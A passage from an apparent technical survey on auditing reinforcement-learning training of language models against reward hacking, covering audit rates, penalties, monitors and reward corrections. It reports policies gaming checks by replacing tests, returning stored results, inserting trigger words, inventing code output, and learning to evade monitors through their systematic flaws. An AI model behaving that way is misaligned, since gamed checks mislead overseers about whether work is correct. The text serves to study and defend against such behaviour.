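A risk-neutral person would also cheat under random audits at a 33% rate, because an accepted error earns 1.52 on average (−2.5 when caught and 3.5 otherwise), while an honest failure earns 0.5. The failure of these audits therefore does not by itself show that a policy behaves differently from a calculating person.

A separate pair of LeetCode comparisons is more informative. Li and colleagues audited 40% of approved outputs at random and gave caught errors −11.5. An accepted error then earns

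$$0.4\times(-11.5)+0.6\times3.5=-2.5$$

on average, 3 points less than a failure. A risk-neutral person who understood these odds would stop cheating, whether the auditor picked whole groups or single outputs. The policy did not stop in either seed when the auditor picked whole groups. With single outputs, it made 39 and 32 percentage points fewer errors in the last ten steps, although in one of the two seeds errors still climbed back to 14%.

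The training runs differed only in how the auditor grouped the checks, and deterrence theory gives no reason for that to matter so much. Dividing by the standard deviation can explain the difference in results. In the previous section's example with the same audit rate and penalty, only separate audits brought the average hack mass below zero.

Countdown-Code gave similar results. When each individual output had a 28% chance of being audited and the penalty was weighted by the inverse of that chance, an accepted error again earned less on average than a failure. Errors ended at 19% with the division and 0.8% without it, with one seed for each.

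### Predicting the outcome from the starting policy

If the arithmetic of the updates determines a run's result, the result should be predictable before the run starts. Li and colleagues took about 1,000 prompts, sampled outputs from the starting policy and calculated the hack mass that each audit scheme would leave. They predicted that accepted errors would end below 2% if the hack mass was negative and at 10% or more if it was positive.

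The prediction held in 33 of 39 runs. The researchers had recorded it in advance for 16 of the 39, and it was right for 13 of those. The other three ended between the two thresholds. Two runs they had expected to succeed ended at 2.2% and 3.4%, and one they had expected to fail ended at 7.9%. The run that ended at 7.9% was the one whose heavy penalty wore off. The researchers predicted that its continuation would end below 10%, but it reached 40%. They didn't include the continuation in the count.

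The other three misses were all among the four runs with a 40% audit rate and a reward of −11.5. For whole-group audits, the calculated hack mass was only −0.002, so its sign was a weak basis for a prediction. A calculation at the start also can't account for how the policy changes after the first update, or for errors that later spread to other kinds of group.

A more negative hack mass did not mean a better run. The researchers built a scheme that audited parts of groups and achieved a lower hack mass than the simpler rule of auditing the fewest approvals first. But in a single LeetCode run from a later starting point, with a 20% budget, the scheme ended with 48% errors, compared with 31% for the simpler rule. The 31% is also concerning, because the same rule and budget had brought errors close to zero from the earlier starting point.

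The record of 33 out of 39 is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the runs repeat the same scheme with a different seed. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't compare the method with a simple baseline. Still, the calculation correctly separated schemes that used the same penalty and budget, which comparing average penalties alone could not have done.

### Accuracy lost to noisy corrections

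An audit correction can be correct on average and still make the policy worse at its task. In Countdown-Code, Li and colleagues tested two unbiased methods at about the same cost as their rule. One weighted the reward of each caught error and did not divide by the standard deviation. The other was the group-level correction. Both reduced accepted errors to about 2% or less in all three seeds, but the resulting policies solved fewer test problems.

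| Method in Countdown-Code | Test accuracy compared with fewest approvals first, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Weighted rewards for single outputs | 6.1 to 11.8 lower |
| Group-level correction | 8.0 to 11.5 lower |
| Every approved output audited | Between 2.2 lower and 2.1 higher |

In one seed, about 52% of answers were correct with the fewest-approvals rule and 41% with weighted rewards. Some answers in the weaker runs were cut off at the length limit. But when the researchers let the policies continue all 1,779 such answers in the weighted-reward comparison, only nine became correct.

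Noise caused the two unbiased methods to lose accuracy, since their average update is the same as a full audit's and the full audit did not lose accuracy. Auditing groups with few approvals first biases the update, because errors in other groups may have no chance of being caught, but it also reduces the random variation in each update. This method came within about two points of the full audit with 28% as many audits.

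In one seed, the researchers recovered most of the loss by allocating audits differently, giving groups with fewer approvals a higher probability of the group-level correction. Test accuracy rose by 6.8 points, to 1.2 points below the result with their own rule. Setting those probabilities took 5,250 verdicts on a separate set of outputs, more than three times as many as the training run used.

On LeetCode, the group-level correction caused no detectable loss of accuracy. This is only weak reassurance, because accuracy on that task hardly changed even when accepted errors were widespread.

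### Projected audit correction

Moya and colleagues tested the projected correction from the previous section. It changes the update instead of the rewards, to move probability from accepted errors to correct outputs.

Their language-model test makes sure that the optimizer can't shrink this correction. Let $d$ be the step that the optimizer takes from the cheap rewards and $v$ the projected direction. The total change in the parameters is

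$$\Delta\theta=d-b\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert},\qquad b=\max\{\lVert d\rVert,\;0.25\,\eta\sqrt m\},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $m$ the number of trained parameters. The correction is always at least as long as the ordinary step. One caught error therefore produces a full-sized correction, whether the audit rate is 25% or 100%.

In the task, the model replaces each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table. The cheap check covers only the last pair. Every prompt includes a hint with a correct last pair and at least one mistake before it, so copying the hint produces an error that the check accepts. The researchers first trained the model on examples of correct, copied and rejected answers. After this training, 30.5% of its answers were correct and 39.1% were accepted errors.

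| Training from that starting point | Correct answers | Accepted errors | Average number of audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without audits | 2.2% | 97.2% | 0 |
| Projected correction, all approvals audited | 97.2% | 1.7% | 293 |
| Projected correction, 25% audited | 95.2% | 4.4% | 72 |
| Correction without projection, 25% audited | 96.1% | 3.4% | not reported |

The effect is very large and appeared in all five seeds. The projection mattered less. With full audits, correctness after five rounds was 85% with the projection and 66% without it, but the simpler correction caught up by the end.

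This task is unusually favorable to partial audits. Nearly all the accepted errors come from copying the hint, so auditing one reveals a lot about the others. Correct answers were also common from the start, so training could reinforce them instead. The same researchers ran a simpler simulation in which only a fixed set of outputs could ever be audited. Errors stayed common when that set was small.

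The method transferred poorly to a larger model. When Li and colleagues applied the original rule to Countdown-Code, where training changes every parameter, the policy collapsed within one step. They then adapted the projection to account for the optimizer's scaling and chose the size of the correction using a separate starting policy. With the adapted projection and a 28% audit rate, accepted errors rose from 25% to 65%, compared with a final rate of 15% without the projection.

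These are single runs of an adapted method, and the original guarantees no longer apply. But they point to a weakness: the cheap reward reinforces errors at every step, and the projection prevents the correction from directly opposing that reward's direction.

### Penalties and screening with an imperfect check

An automatic *monitor* can check every output, including those a sampled audit would skip, but it misjudges some. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) studies monitors in three tasks, including the LeetCode task that Li and colleagues later used. An earlier workshop paper, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), reports that the best methods matched the performance of models trained without a loophole.

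The LeetCode experiments started with a model that had not yet learned to cheat and attempted to in only 0.09% of outputs. Without a monitor, the policy found the loophole after 80 to 100 training steps, and after 200 steps about 79% of its outputs on test problems were accepted errors.

The study compared two responses to a flagged output. A *penalty* removed the output's reward for passing the tests, leaving it with 0.5, the same reward as an honest failure. *Screening* dropped the output from the update. With a perfect monitor, accepted errors were about 0% with the penalty and 0.9% with screening. Attempts to cheat still grew under screening, because programs that solved the problem and also replaced the test kept earning full reward.

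A reward of 0.5 was enough here, although it left errors in Li and colleagues' fully audited runs. The two sets of runs are only loosely comparable because they used different learning rates and lengths, but preventing a policy from learning to cheat may be easier than removing the behavior later.

The researchers then made the perfect monitor wrong on a chosen share of outputs. At 90% accuracy, the penalty runs averaged 15% accepted errors, because one run failed badly. When the monitor misses 10% of errors, an error earns

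$$0.9\times0.5+0.1\times3.5=0.8$$

on average, which is better than an honest failure. The formula for a fixed penalty shows that caught errors would have to receive less than about 0.17 to reverse this. The researchers suggested −0.5, but noted that a harsher penalty would do more damage to good outputs that the monitor flags by mistake.

Less accurate monitors harmed screening and penalties in different ways. Across all accuracy levels, accepted errors rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. Screening preserved problem-solving ability slightly better, by 2.3 percentage points on average. But as it removed more outputs, the batch shrank and the errors it missed had more influence on the update. When Li and colleagues trained only on audited groups, they almost eliminated accepted errors, but 34% of the policy's responses to test problems contained no final answer.

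Accuracy alone did not predict which monitors worked. One monitor that read the model's internal activity was right on only 80% of outputs, yet its penalty runs ended with no accepted errors, a better result than the perfect monitor achieved when degraded to 90% accuracy. Random and systematic mistakes also have different effects over time. Wong, Engels and Nanda found that policies can learn to evade highly accurate monitors by exploiting their systematic flaws. Randomly chosen audits with reliable verdicts give a policy no such pattern to exploit.

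They also found that adding easier problems can reduce accepted errors, which is consistent with an accepted error getting a smaller advantage when much of its group also passes.

### Why success at 20% does not imply success at 1%

All of these experiments used small models and tasks where a program could identify every accepted error. Li and colleagues' stronger check was practical to run on all outputs, which is how they measured the results, and it finished before each update. A mathematician who needs two days to judge a proof would either hold up training or deliver a verdict after the policy had changed. The audit verdicts also contained no mistakes, so the results don't include the harm from penalizing good outputs.

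Reliability is hard to judge from a few seeds, especially when runs tend to either succeed or fail completely. Three successes in three runs are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. The random schemes failed by wide margins in every seed, so targeting clearly has an advantage in LeetCode, but the targeted scheme's failure rate over hundreds of runs is unknown.

The audited runs also began when about a quarter or more of the outputs were accepted errors, so the auditors had many to catch. At the original model's rate of 0.09%, batches of 256 outputs would contain one attempt to cheat about every four steps. If auditors checked a third of the outputs, they would take 13 steps on average to catch the first attempt. Starting with the groups that have the fewest approvals might work better, since an early error on a hard prompt may be the only approval in its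 group, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

A 1% audit rate would produce far fewer corrections. Li and colleagues' failed 10% run had about 200 approved outputs per step, so a 1% rate would mean about two audits per step. More than 100 accepted errors would go into the same update with their full reward.

Giving each caught error more weight would make up for this only on average. Lowering the audit rate from 28% to 1% would increase the standard deviation of the group-level correction about sixfold, and at 28% the noise already appears to have reduced accuracy in Countdown-Code by 8 to 12 points. In the digit task, the starting policy produces about six accepted errors per round. Auditing 1% of outputs would catch an error in about 6% of rounds, or roughly once in the 20-round run if the number of errors stayed the same.

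Larger batches or longer runs would produce more catches at the same audit rate, so auditing 1% of outputs could be enough in a big training run. None of these teams tried that. The lowest audit rate that worked was 10%, and it needed an amplified correction.

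## Choosing which outputs the experts review

When audits are scarce, the best outputs to review depend on the auditor's aim. An auditor may want to measure how common accepted errors are, find a loophole that nobody has noticed, or train the policy away from errors it already makes. A selection method that works well for one aim can be nearly useless for another.

### Splitting 500 audits

Suppose the cheap feedback has approved 10,000 outputs, and a signal such as disagreement between raters marks 1,000 of them as suspicious. If 20% of the suspicious outputs and 1% of the 9,000 routine ones are errors, there are 200 errors among the suspicious outputs and 90 among the routine ones. The experts have time to audit 500 outputs.

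Suppose experts can audit 500 of 10,000 outputs. Of these outputs, 1,000 look suspicious and contain 200 errors, while the other 9,000 look routine and contain 90. Auditing 500 outputs chosen at random finds about 15 errors. Auditing 500 suspicious outputs finds about 100, but doesn't measure how many errors the routine outputs contain. Auditing a random 400 of the suspicious outputs and a random 100 of the routine ones finds about 81 errors and still gives an estimate of the total. Inverse-probability weighting counts each suspicious error as 2.5 errors (1,000/400) and each routine error as 90 (9,000/100), so finding 80 suspicious errors and one routine error gives the correct total of 290.

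This estimate is fragile because so much depends on the routine audits. There is a 37% chance that they find no errors, which would lower the estimate to about 200, and finding two would raise it to about 380. If group $g$ has $N_g$ outputs, an error rate of $e_g$ and $n_g$ audits, the standard error of the estimated total is approximately

$$\sqrt{\sum_g \frac{N_g^2\,e_g(1-e_g)}{n_g}}.$$

| Routine audits | Suspicious audits | Errors found | Standard error of the estimated total |
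|---|---|---|---|
| About 450 | About 50 (all 500 chosen at random) | 15 | 75 |
| 346 | 154 | 34 | 58 |
| 250 | 250 | 53 | 62 |
| 100 | 400 | 81 | 92 |
| 0 | 500 | 100 | No estimate |

The 100/400 split finds more than five times as many errors as random selection but estimates the total less precisely. The most precise split is 346/154, which makes a suspicious output four times as likely to be audited as a routine one, even though the suspicious output is twenty times as likely to be wrong. An even split is almost as precise and finds about 50% more errors, so it is a reasonable choice for an auditor who wants both to find errors and to estimate the total.

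Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give a general method for this kind of targeting. It collects more labels where a model is uncertain, relies on the model's predictions where the model is confident, and still produces valid confidence intervals. In tests on data from opinion research, census analysis and proteomics, they report that it needs far fewer labels than methods that fix the sample in advance.

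The gain depends on the quality of the uncertainty scores. If the suspicion signal in the example did not predict errors, both groups would have an error rate of 2.9%, and the 100/400 split would have a standard error of about 151, twice that of random selection. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) describes a method that mixes targeted and uniform sampling in proportions that depend on how reliable the scores are. The method guarantees an estimate no worse than uniform sampling would give.

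The number of errors found is a poor measure of how well an audit finds new exploits, since 80 of the 81 errors could be the same familiar mistake. Suppose a new exploit occurs in ten of the 10,000 outputs. Random selection has a 40% chance of finding at least one of them, whether they look suspicious or routine. The 100/400 split has a 99% chance if all ten look suspicious and an 11% chance if all ten look routine. Auditing only suspicious outputs can't find an exploit that looks routine.

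### What the signals miss

Sending experts the outputs that raters disagree about is least helpful for catching persuasive errors. Suppose three people rate each output independently. If half of all raters would approve a particular error, the three disagree 75% of the time. If 90% would approve it, they disagree only 27% of the time. They disagree 14% of the time about a good output that 95% of raters would approve, so disagreement barely distinguishes the persuasive error from the good output. Training that makes errors more convincing, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, therefore makes disagreement less useful for finding them. Raters also disagree about taste, and an expert can't settle those cases by finding a mistake.

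Auditing outputs where the reward model is uncertain can miss errors in a similar way. A developer can train several reward models and audit the outputs on which their scores differ most, but models trained on the same ratings can all give an output a similar wrong score.

A reward model can also be uncertain about outputs that hardly matter. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must go around an obstacle to reach a goal. Choosing where to label by uncertainty alone can put labels on places far from any good route. The paper's method instead selects uncertain places from which the agent can reach places that currently seem valuable.

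The method builds on *Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025), a study of which rewards to label when only a few can be labeled. The most useful labels kept the agent on the best routes or helped it recover after a wrong turn. Choosing places uniformly at random was surprisingly effective in some problems, because places that rarely appeared in the data could still be important. Both studies used fixed collections of recorded behavior and did not train language models. But the same concern applies to text, since a reward model may be very unsure about gibberish that the policy almost never writes.

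Reviewing outputs with unusually high scores can reveal over-optimization, but the policy's best outputs also get high scores, so experts may spend much of their time confirming good work. This method also misses errors in outputs with ordinary scores. A test suite that gives only 0 or 1 has no unusually high scores, although a sudden pass on a prompt that the policy nearly always fails may serve the same purpose.

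User complaints are a good source of outputs for experts to audit because they can reveal kinds of error that neither the raters nor the developer thought of. But they arrive only after people have used the model, and only from users who noticed a problem and reported it. Users may never complain about a wrong medical figure that sounds right, and many may complain about a correct answer they didn't want. Nobody knows the chance that a given error leads to a complaint, so developers can't weight the number of complaints to estimate an error rate.

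### Choosing labels by their effect on the update

An auditor who wants to change the policy can choose outputs by how much a true label would alter the next update. Wang, Lu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems in *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026). The cheap feedback was a majority vote. The policy answered each problem eight times, and training rewarded the most common answer. The researchers could request the true answer for 20% of the problems.

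Their measure, the *corrective advantage gap*, is the distance between the advantages under the majority vote, $\tilde A$, and those under the true answer, $A$:

$$s=\lVert A-\tilde A\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{8}(A_i-\tilde A_i)^2}.$$

If the majority is right, the true answer changes nothing and the gap is zero. If seven answers share a mistake and the eighth is right, the vote gives each wrong answer an advantage of +0.38 and the right one −2.65. Using the true answer reverses every sign, and the gap is 5.66, the maximum. If the eighth answer is also wrong, using the true answer makes all the advantages zero and the gap is 2.83. A label is therefore most useful when the majority is wrong but the policy has produced some correct answers that training could reinforce.

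The example also shows why disagreement among answers is an unreliable guide to which outputs experts should review. Seven of the eight answers match, which looks like strong agreement, yet a true label would reverse the whole update. Wang and colleagues tried choosing the problems with the most varied answers and, separately, those with answers to which the policy assigned the lowest probability. Neither method did much better or worse than choosing at random.

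The gap can't be calculated without the true answer, so the researchers compared an *oracle* that was given every true answer in advance with CARE, a usable version that estimates the gap. CARE has two small classifiers that use the policy's internal activations, the lengths of its answers and how the votes split. One estimates whether the majority is right. For problems where the majority seems unreliable, the other predicts how many of the minority answers are correct, which is enough to calculate the expected gap. CARE then obtains true answers for the problems with the largest expected gaps.

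The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on six sets of competition and other mathematics problems. The first three models are versions of Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

| True labels used in training | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 | 26.3 |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 | 26.2 |
| 20%, most varied answers | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 | 25.5 |
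| 20%, least probable answers | 22.2 | 32.7 | 36.2 | 26.3 |
| 20%, largest gap (oracle) | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 | 27.6 |
| 20%, chosen by CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 | 30.1 |
| All | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 | 30.1 |

CARE scored 2 to 4 points higher than the oracle, even though it has to guess what the oracle is given, because the two methods treated the unlabeled problems differently. The oracle runs trained on the majority vote for the other 80% of problems, including many where the vote was wrong. CARE kept the vote for only the 10% to 25% of problems where it seemed most reliable, gave those less weight according to its confidence, and dropped the rest.

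The other schemes also improved when Wang and colleagues removed the majority-vote labels and trained only on true labels. CARE still beat most of them, but the 2 to 4 points in the table come mainly from discarding doubtful feedback and don't show that CARE selects better than the oracle. Its selection did help somewhat, since performance fell when the researchers replaced the second classifier with a random choice.

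Li and colleagues tested the same criterion in Countdown-Code, also selecting with true labels. In one seed, it eliminated accepted errors and matched the accuracy of their own rule with 648 audits instead of 1,403, mostly by skipping groups where an audit would change nothing. This is an estimate of how many audits perfect selection could save, because a real auditor wouldn't know in advance which groups to skip.

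These savings may not carry over to other kinds of output. In mathematics, one correct answer is enough to grade all eight attempts at a problem. Essays and proofs usually need a separate verdict for each output, so labeling a whole group takes much more expert work.

A simpler approach is to label hard prompts. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) used GRPO to train models on a tenth of the available problems, choosing the hardest tenth, the easiest, a middle band or a random selection. On grade-school mathematics, training on the hardest tenth raised the accuracy of three models by 34 to 39 percentage points, compared with 3 to 15 for the easiest tenth.

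The reason is that GRPO learns nothing from a prompt when all the outputs for it get the same reward, which soon happens with easy prompts. In the mathematics runs, the hardest prompts still had mixed results in 30% to 40% of training steps, compared with 4% to 8% for the easiest. The policy would also learn nothing from prompts it never solves, so the "hard" prompts have to be ones it solves occasionally.

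The study's evidence is weaker than its title suggests. For the mathematics problems, gains from a random tenth were only 1 to 5 points smaller than gains from the hardest tenth. The hardest tenth had a larger advantage, 4 to 15 points, in a task about tracking swapped objects, but it contained only about a dozen puzzles.

Pikus and colleagues also measured difficulty by checking the model's answers against the correct ones for the whole pool, so their selection method required the labels it was meant to make unnecessary. A developer without those labels would have to judge difficulty by how often the cheap feedback approves the model's outputs. That can make a hard prompt look easy, because a policy that has found a loophole may get all its outputs approved without solving the problem.

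### Groups with many approvals or few

Two teams that studied audits of GRPO groups recommend opposite priorities. Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman, whose group-level correction appeared earlier, favor groups with many approvals, while Li and colleagues start with those with the fewest. According to Li and colleagues, Sakib's team wanted to reduce noise in estimates of what a full test suite would show. Sakib's team worked with fixed records of coding agents and did not train a policy on the results.

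The two aims can conflict. Suppose outputs come in groups of 16, and each group has a 30% chance that all its approvals are wrong, and otherwise they are all correct. A group with two approvals then contains either no errors or two, and a group with twelve approvals contains either none or twelve. Leaving the group with twelve approvals unaudited creates much more uncertainty about the total number of errors, even after allowing for the extra work of checking it.

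| Approvals in the group | Variance in the number of errors | Variance per audit | Advantage of an uncaught error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 2.56 |
| 12 | 30.24 | 2.52 | 0.56 |

An auditor who wants to count errors should therefore start with the group of twelve, where each audit removes six times as much variance. If the goal is to stop training from reinforcing errors, the auditor should start with the group of two, because training reinforces each error there more than four times as strongly. The larger group is better for counting only because its errors occur together. If each approval were wrong independently, an audit would remove the same variance in either group.

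However, reducing noise doesn't always favor auditing groups with many approvals. If audits find that every approval in a group is wrong and apply the reflected reward, they reverse all the group's advantages. The sum of the squared changes is 60 in both groups, but the group with more approvals takes twelve audits and the other takes two. In this case, auditing the group with fewer approvals reduces more noise in the advantages per audit.

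This fits the improved group-level correction in Countdown-Code, where Li and colleagues favored groups with few approvals to reduce the variance of the corrected advantages. The best groups to audit therefore depend on the quantity being estimated, where the errors are, and whether the aim is to estimate or to train.

### Why targeted audits need a random floor

A targeted scheme can push training toward the errors that its signal misses. Consider a group of eight outputs with two suspicious errors, two errors that look routine, and four honest failures. An approved output gets a reward of 1, a failure gets 0, and a caught error gets −1. Without audits, all four errors are approved, and subtracting the group's average gives each an advantage of +0.5. If experts catch the two suspicious errors, the average falls to 0 and the advantage of each routine-looking error rises to +1. Dividing by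 the standard deviation, as GRPO does, makes this increase smaller but doesn't remove it.

This happens whenever the policy produces some errors that the signal misses, even if the policy has no information about the audits. In experiments by Wong, Engels and Nanda, policies that learned to evade monitors produced such errors.

A *random floor* gives every eligible output some chance of an audit, however routine it looks. In the 100/400 split, each routine output has a 1 in 90 chance. Suppose training leaves the total number of errors unchanged, but the 200 errors that used to look suspicious now look routine. Auditing only suspicious outputs would then find no errors instead of 100, and training would seem to have been a complete success. The 100 routine audits would find about three errors instead of one. That difference could be chance in a single batch, but over five batches they would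 find about 16 instead of 5, which is hard to dismiss as chance.

A targeting rule can also stop working when errors spread to outputs it doesn't select, even if the errors look the same as before. In LeetCode runs where a caught error earned the same reward as an honest failure, Li and colleagues found that errors spread beyond the groups with few approvals. At first, about half of all errors were in groups with at least 12 approvals out of 16. That share later rose above 80%, and the eight groups with the fewest approvals then contained no more errors than eight chosen at random. When caught errors received the lower, reflected reward, errors disappeared before they spread this way.

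The floor can be a small part of the budget. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026) used models to flag passages in company filings for a study of what companies disclose about AI, and had people check a sample. The first round of checks covered 120 of 223 flagged passages, 21 of 37 borderline ones, and 59 of the 1,740 that no model had flagged. Each missed passage found in the last group counts as about 29 in the estimates. The researchers also used the checked passages to improve the models' instructions, but they calculated their main estimates from the weighted human labels alone, so a flaw in the models could not bias those estimates.

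CARE has no such floor. It requests true answers only for problems where its first classifier marks the majority vote as unreliable, so if the classifier accepts a wrong vote, no label corrects it. The classifiers also learn from the labels CARE requests, so they get no evidence about this kind of mistake. Using a few labels on randomly chosen problems where the classifier accepts the vote would provide that evidence.

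The floor has to be truly random to be useful. Software should draw the sample after the policy has written its outputs and record each output's chance of selection. If experts pick a few normal-looking outputs themselves, they may avoid long or tedious ones, and nobody can calculate the right weights.

A small floor can reveal errors in routine-looking outputs, but penalizing those errors usually isn't enough to train the policy to stop making them. At an audit rate of 1 in 90, a caught error would need a reward below −89 to score worse than an honest failure on average, and such rare penalties would make training noisy. The audit findings are more useful for changing the targeting rule. If the routine audits turn up a program that stores its expected results, the developer can write a detector for stored results and move matching outputs into the suspicious group, where experts audit 40%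 of them instead of about 1%. The developer still has to keep the floor, because the policy may next produce an error that the new detector misses.

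## Using audit verdicts to correct the cheap reward

An audit penalty changes the reward of an output that an expert has judged. The verdict is also evidence of how reliable the cheap feedback is, so a developer can use it to change the rewards of outputs that no expert has seen. One method estimates how often the feedback is wrong and uses a formula to adjust every reward. Another retrains the reward model on the audited outputs or trains a separate detector on them.

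### Adjusting every reward for known error rates

Let $f$ be the share of wrong outputs that the cheap feedback approves, and $v$ the share of correct outputs that it rejects. If approval earns 1 and rejection 0, correct outputs earn $1-v$ on average and wrong ones earn $f$. The errors have reduced the gap between them from 1 to $1-f-v$. Subtracting $f$ from each reward $r$ and dividing by the reduced gap restores the intended averages:

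$$\hat r=\frac{r-f}{1-f-v}.$$

With $f=0.2$ and $v=0.1$, an approval becomes 1.14 and a rejection becomes −0.29. A wrong output gets 1.14 in 20% of cases and −0.29 in the other 80%, which averages 0. A correct output averages 1.

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction applied to single outputs, and it needs verdicts on rejected outputs as well as approved ones. In the earlier sample of 400 audits, $f$ is 46%, although only 18.8% of approvals were wrong.

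The four sorting programs show the method's weakness. One of the three wrong programs passes the tests, and the correct one also passes, so $f=1/3$ and $v=0$.

| Program | Corrected reward | Reward from expert | Advantage, average subtracted | Advantage, also divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sorts the list | 1.0 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.00 |
| B: returns stored results | 1.0 | 0 | +0.75 | +1.00 |
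| C: crashes | −0.5 | 0 | −0.75 | −1.00 |
| D: sorts in the wrong order | −0.5 | 0 | −0.75 | −1.00 |

The three wrong programs now have an average reward of 0, but only because the negative rewards for the honest failures, C and D, offset B's reward of 1. B still gets the same reward as A.

The formula adds the same constant to every reward and multiplies them all by the same positive number. Subtracting the group's average removes the constant, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the multiplier, so standard GRPO makes the same update as before. If GRPO skips the division, the advantages grow from 0.5 to 0.75, and training reinforces B more strongly than it did without the correction. If A were the wrong program and B the correct one, $f$, $v$ and the update would all be the same.

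The correction is right on average for each output only if the feedback errs at random, independently at each check. But B passes the three tests every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) contrasts real test suites, whose errors persist from one check to the next, with the randomly flipped rewards used in experiments that found training robust to errors.

### What noise correction has achieved

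Two teams nevertheless report better results with corrections of this kind. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) assume random errors and use one pair of error rates for all prompts. They trained two small language models on grade-school mathematics and converted the scores of existing reward models to approvals and rejections. When they skipped the division by the standard deviation, the correction raised accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 percentage points. On programming problems, where the reward model approved 53% of wrong answers, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

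The correction can help here without identifying any accepted errors. One reward model had $f=0.02$ and $v=0.39$, so the formula multiplied the differences between rewards by 1.7. This increases the reward's weight relative to the KL penalty. A developer could get the same effect by weakening the penalty and adjusting the learning rate.

El Mansouri and colleagues recognize that, in standard GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the formula. They replace the usual standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be if the rewards had no errors. This changes how much each group counts, but approved outputs in the same group still get equal advantages. The estimate can fail in small groups. With $f=0.2$ and $v=0.1$, the estimated variance is negative for a group of eight with one approval. The method then substitutes a small positive number, which largely determines the size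 of that approval's advantage.

Their results suggest that some of the gains could be chance. They tested the formula with the ordinary standard deviation, which should leave the update unchanged, but accuracy fell by 3.7 points with one reward model and rose by 0.8 with the other. The full method's gains over uncorrected GRPO were 2.7 and 2.8 points, both smaller than that 3.7-point drop.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula and calls it the *backward correction*. The paper's *forward correction* needs only $v$, and multiplies the gradient by $v$ for an approved output and by $v-1$ for a rejected one. With $v=0.1$, these weights are 0.1 and −0.9, which equal the original rewards minus 0.9. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the expected policy gradient, so this correction can't separate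 accepted errors from correct outputs either. It can still make updates less noisy or change how much each prompt counts.

To estimate $v$ during training, Cai and colleagues send a random share of rejected answers to a second language model and weight the results by the inverse of that share. Suppose a batch has 300 approvals and 700 rejections, and the second model checks 70 of the rejections and reverses 5. Each reversal counts as 10, which gives an estimated 50 wrongly rejected answers, so $v$ is $50/350$, or 14%. The method assumes that every approved answer is correct. This is reasonable for a strict answer checker that mostly errs by rejecting correct answers in unusual formats, but the method misses any wrong answers the checker approves.

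With the forward correction, these checks raised four models' average accuracy on six sets of math problems by 1.4 to 2.4 points over rule-based rewards. Cai and colleagues also tested errors that depended on an answer's format. The check rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, and both corrections still helped a great deal. But it approved 20% of wrong answers in every format, so the policy had no format to exploit.

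### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls an error *systematic* when it depends on some property of the output, such as a keyword. A systematic false approval is *exploitable* when the policy can produce that property often enough for training to reinforce it.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how checker errors affect training on sums of decimal numbers. They started with a perfect checker, added one kind of error at a time, and trained two models for up to 500 steps. With the perfect checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. Random errors slowed training but hardly changed the final result. A rule that rejected correct answers in a common format had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid that format.

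False approvals that the policy could trigger did more harm. When the checker accepted answers close to the right one, the policy stopped improving early. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the policy learned to begin with that word and also stalled, though most of its reasoning was still correct. When the word was "python", the policy wrote code, invented the code's output and gave that as its answer, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

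The error rate at the start did not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues tried accepting close answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. Each rule accepts fewer wrong answers than accepting close answers on both sides, but training went worse, apparently because the reward pushed the policy's estimates in one direction.

With the tolerance for close answers, $f$ rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, so a correction based on the starting rates would be badly wrong by then. Suppose an auditor measures $f=0.2$ and $v=0.1$, and training then raises $f$ to 0.95. Wrong outputs now have an average corrected reward of $(0.95-0.2)/0.7$, or 1.07, while correct ones still average 1. Measuring $f$ again doesn't help, because $1-f-v$ is now negative and the formula would give rejected outputs a higher reward than approved ones. The cheap feedback no longer gives useful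 information about correctness.

Errors may also cluster within groups. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, studied 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems and estimated a correlation of 0.53 between errors in the same group. By the formula given earlier for audits of the same prompt, eight answers carry about as much information about errors as 1.7 independent ones. For example, if the answers share a format that the checker can't read, averaging over the group won't cancel the mistake. Xin acknowledges that differences in difficulty between prompts could produce some of this correlation, and did not train a model to measure its effect.

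Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the flawed checker with a perfect one at regular steps. Using the perfect checker once every ten steps mostly rescued the runs that had stalled, but the run that collapsed needed it every second step. In most cases the policy kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The flawed checker then approved every output and had no effect on the update, so the policy learned from the steps that used the perfect checker. Using experts this way is expensive, because checking one step in ten takes 12,800 verdicts over 500 steps with 256 outputs each.

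### Retraining the reward model on audited outputs

A reward model or detector can use more of the information in each verdict than two error rates capture. If experts reject several programs with stored results, a detector can learn to recognize similar ones and lower their reward. It can therefore score B below A, which the formula cannot do.

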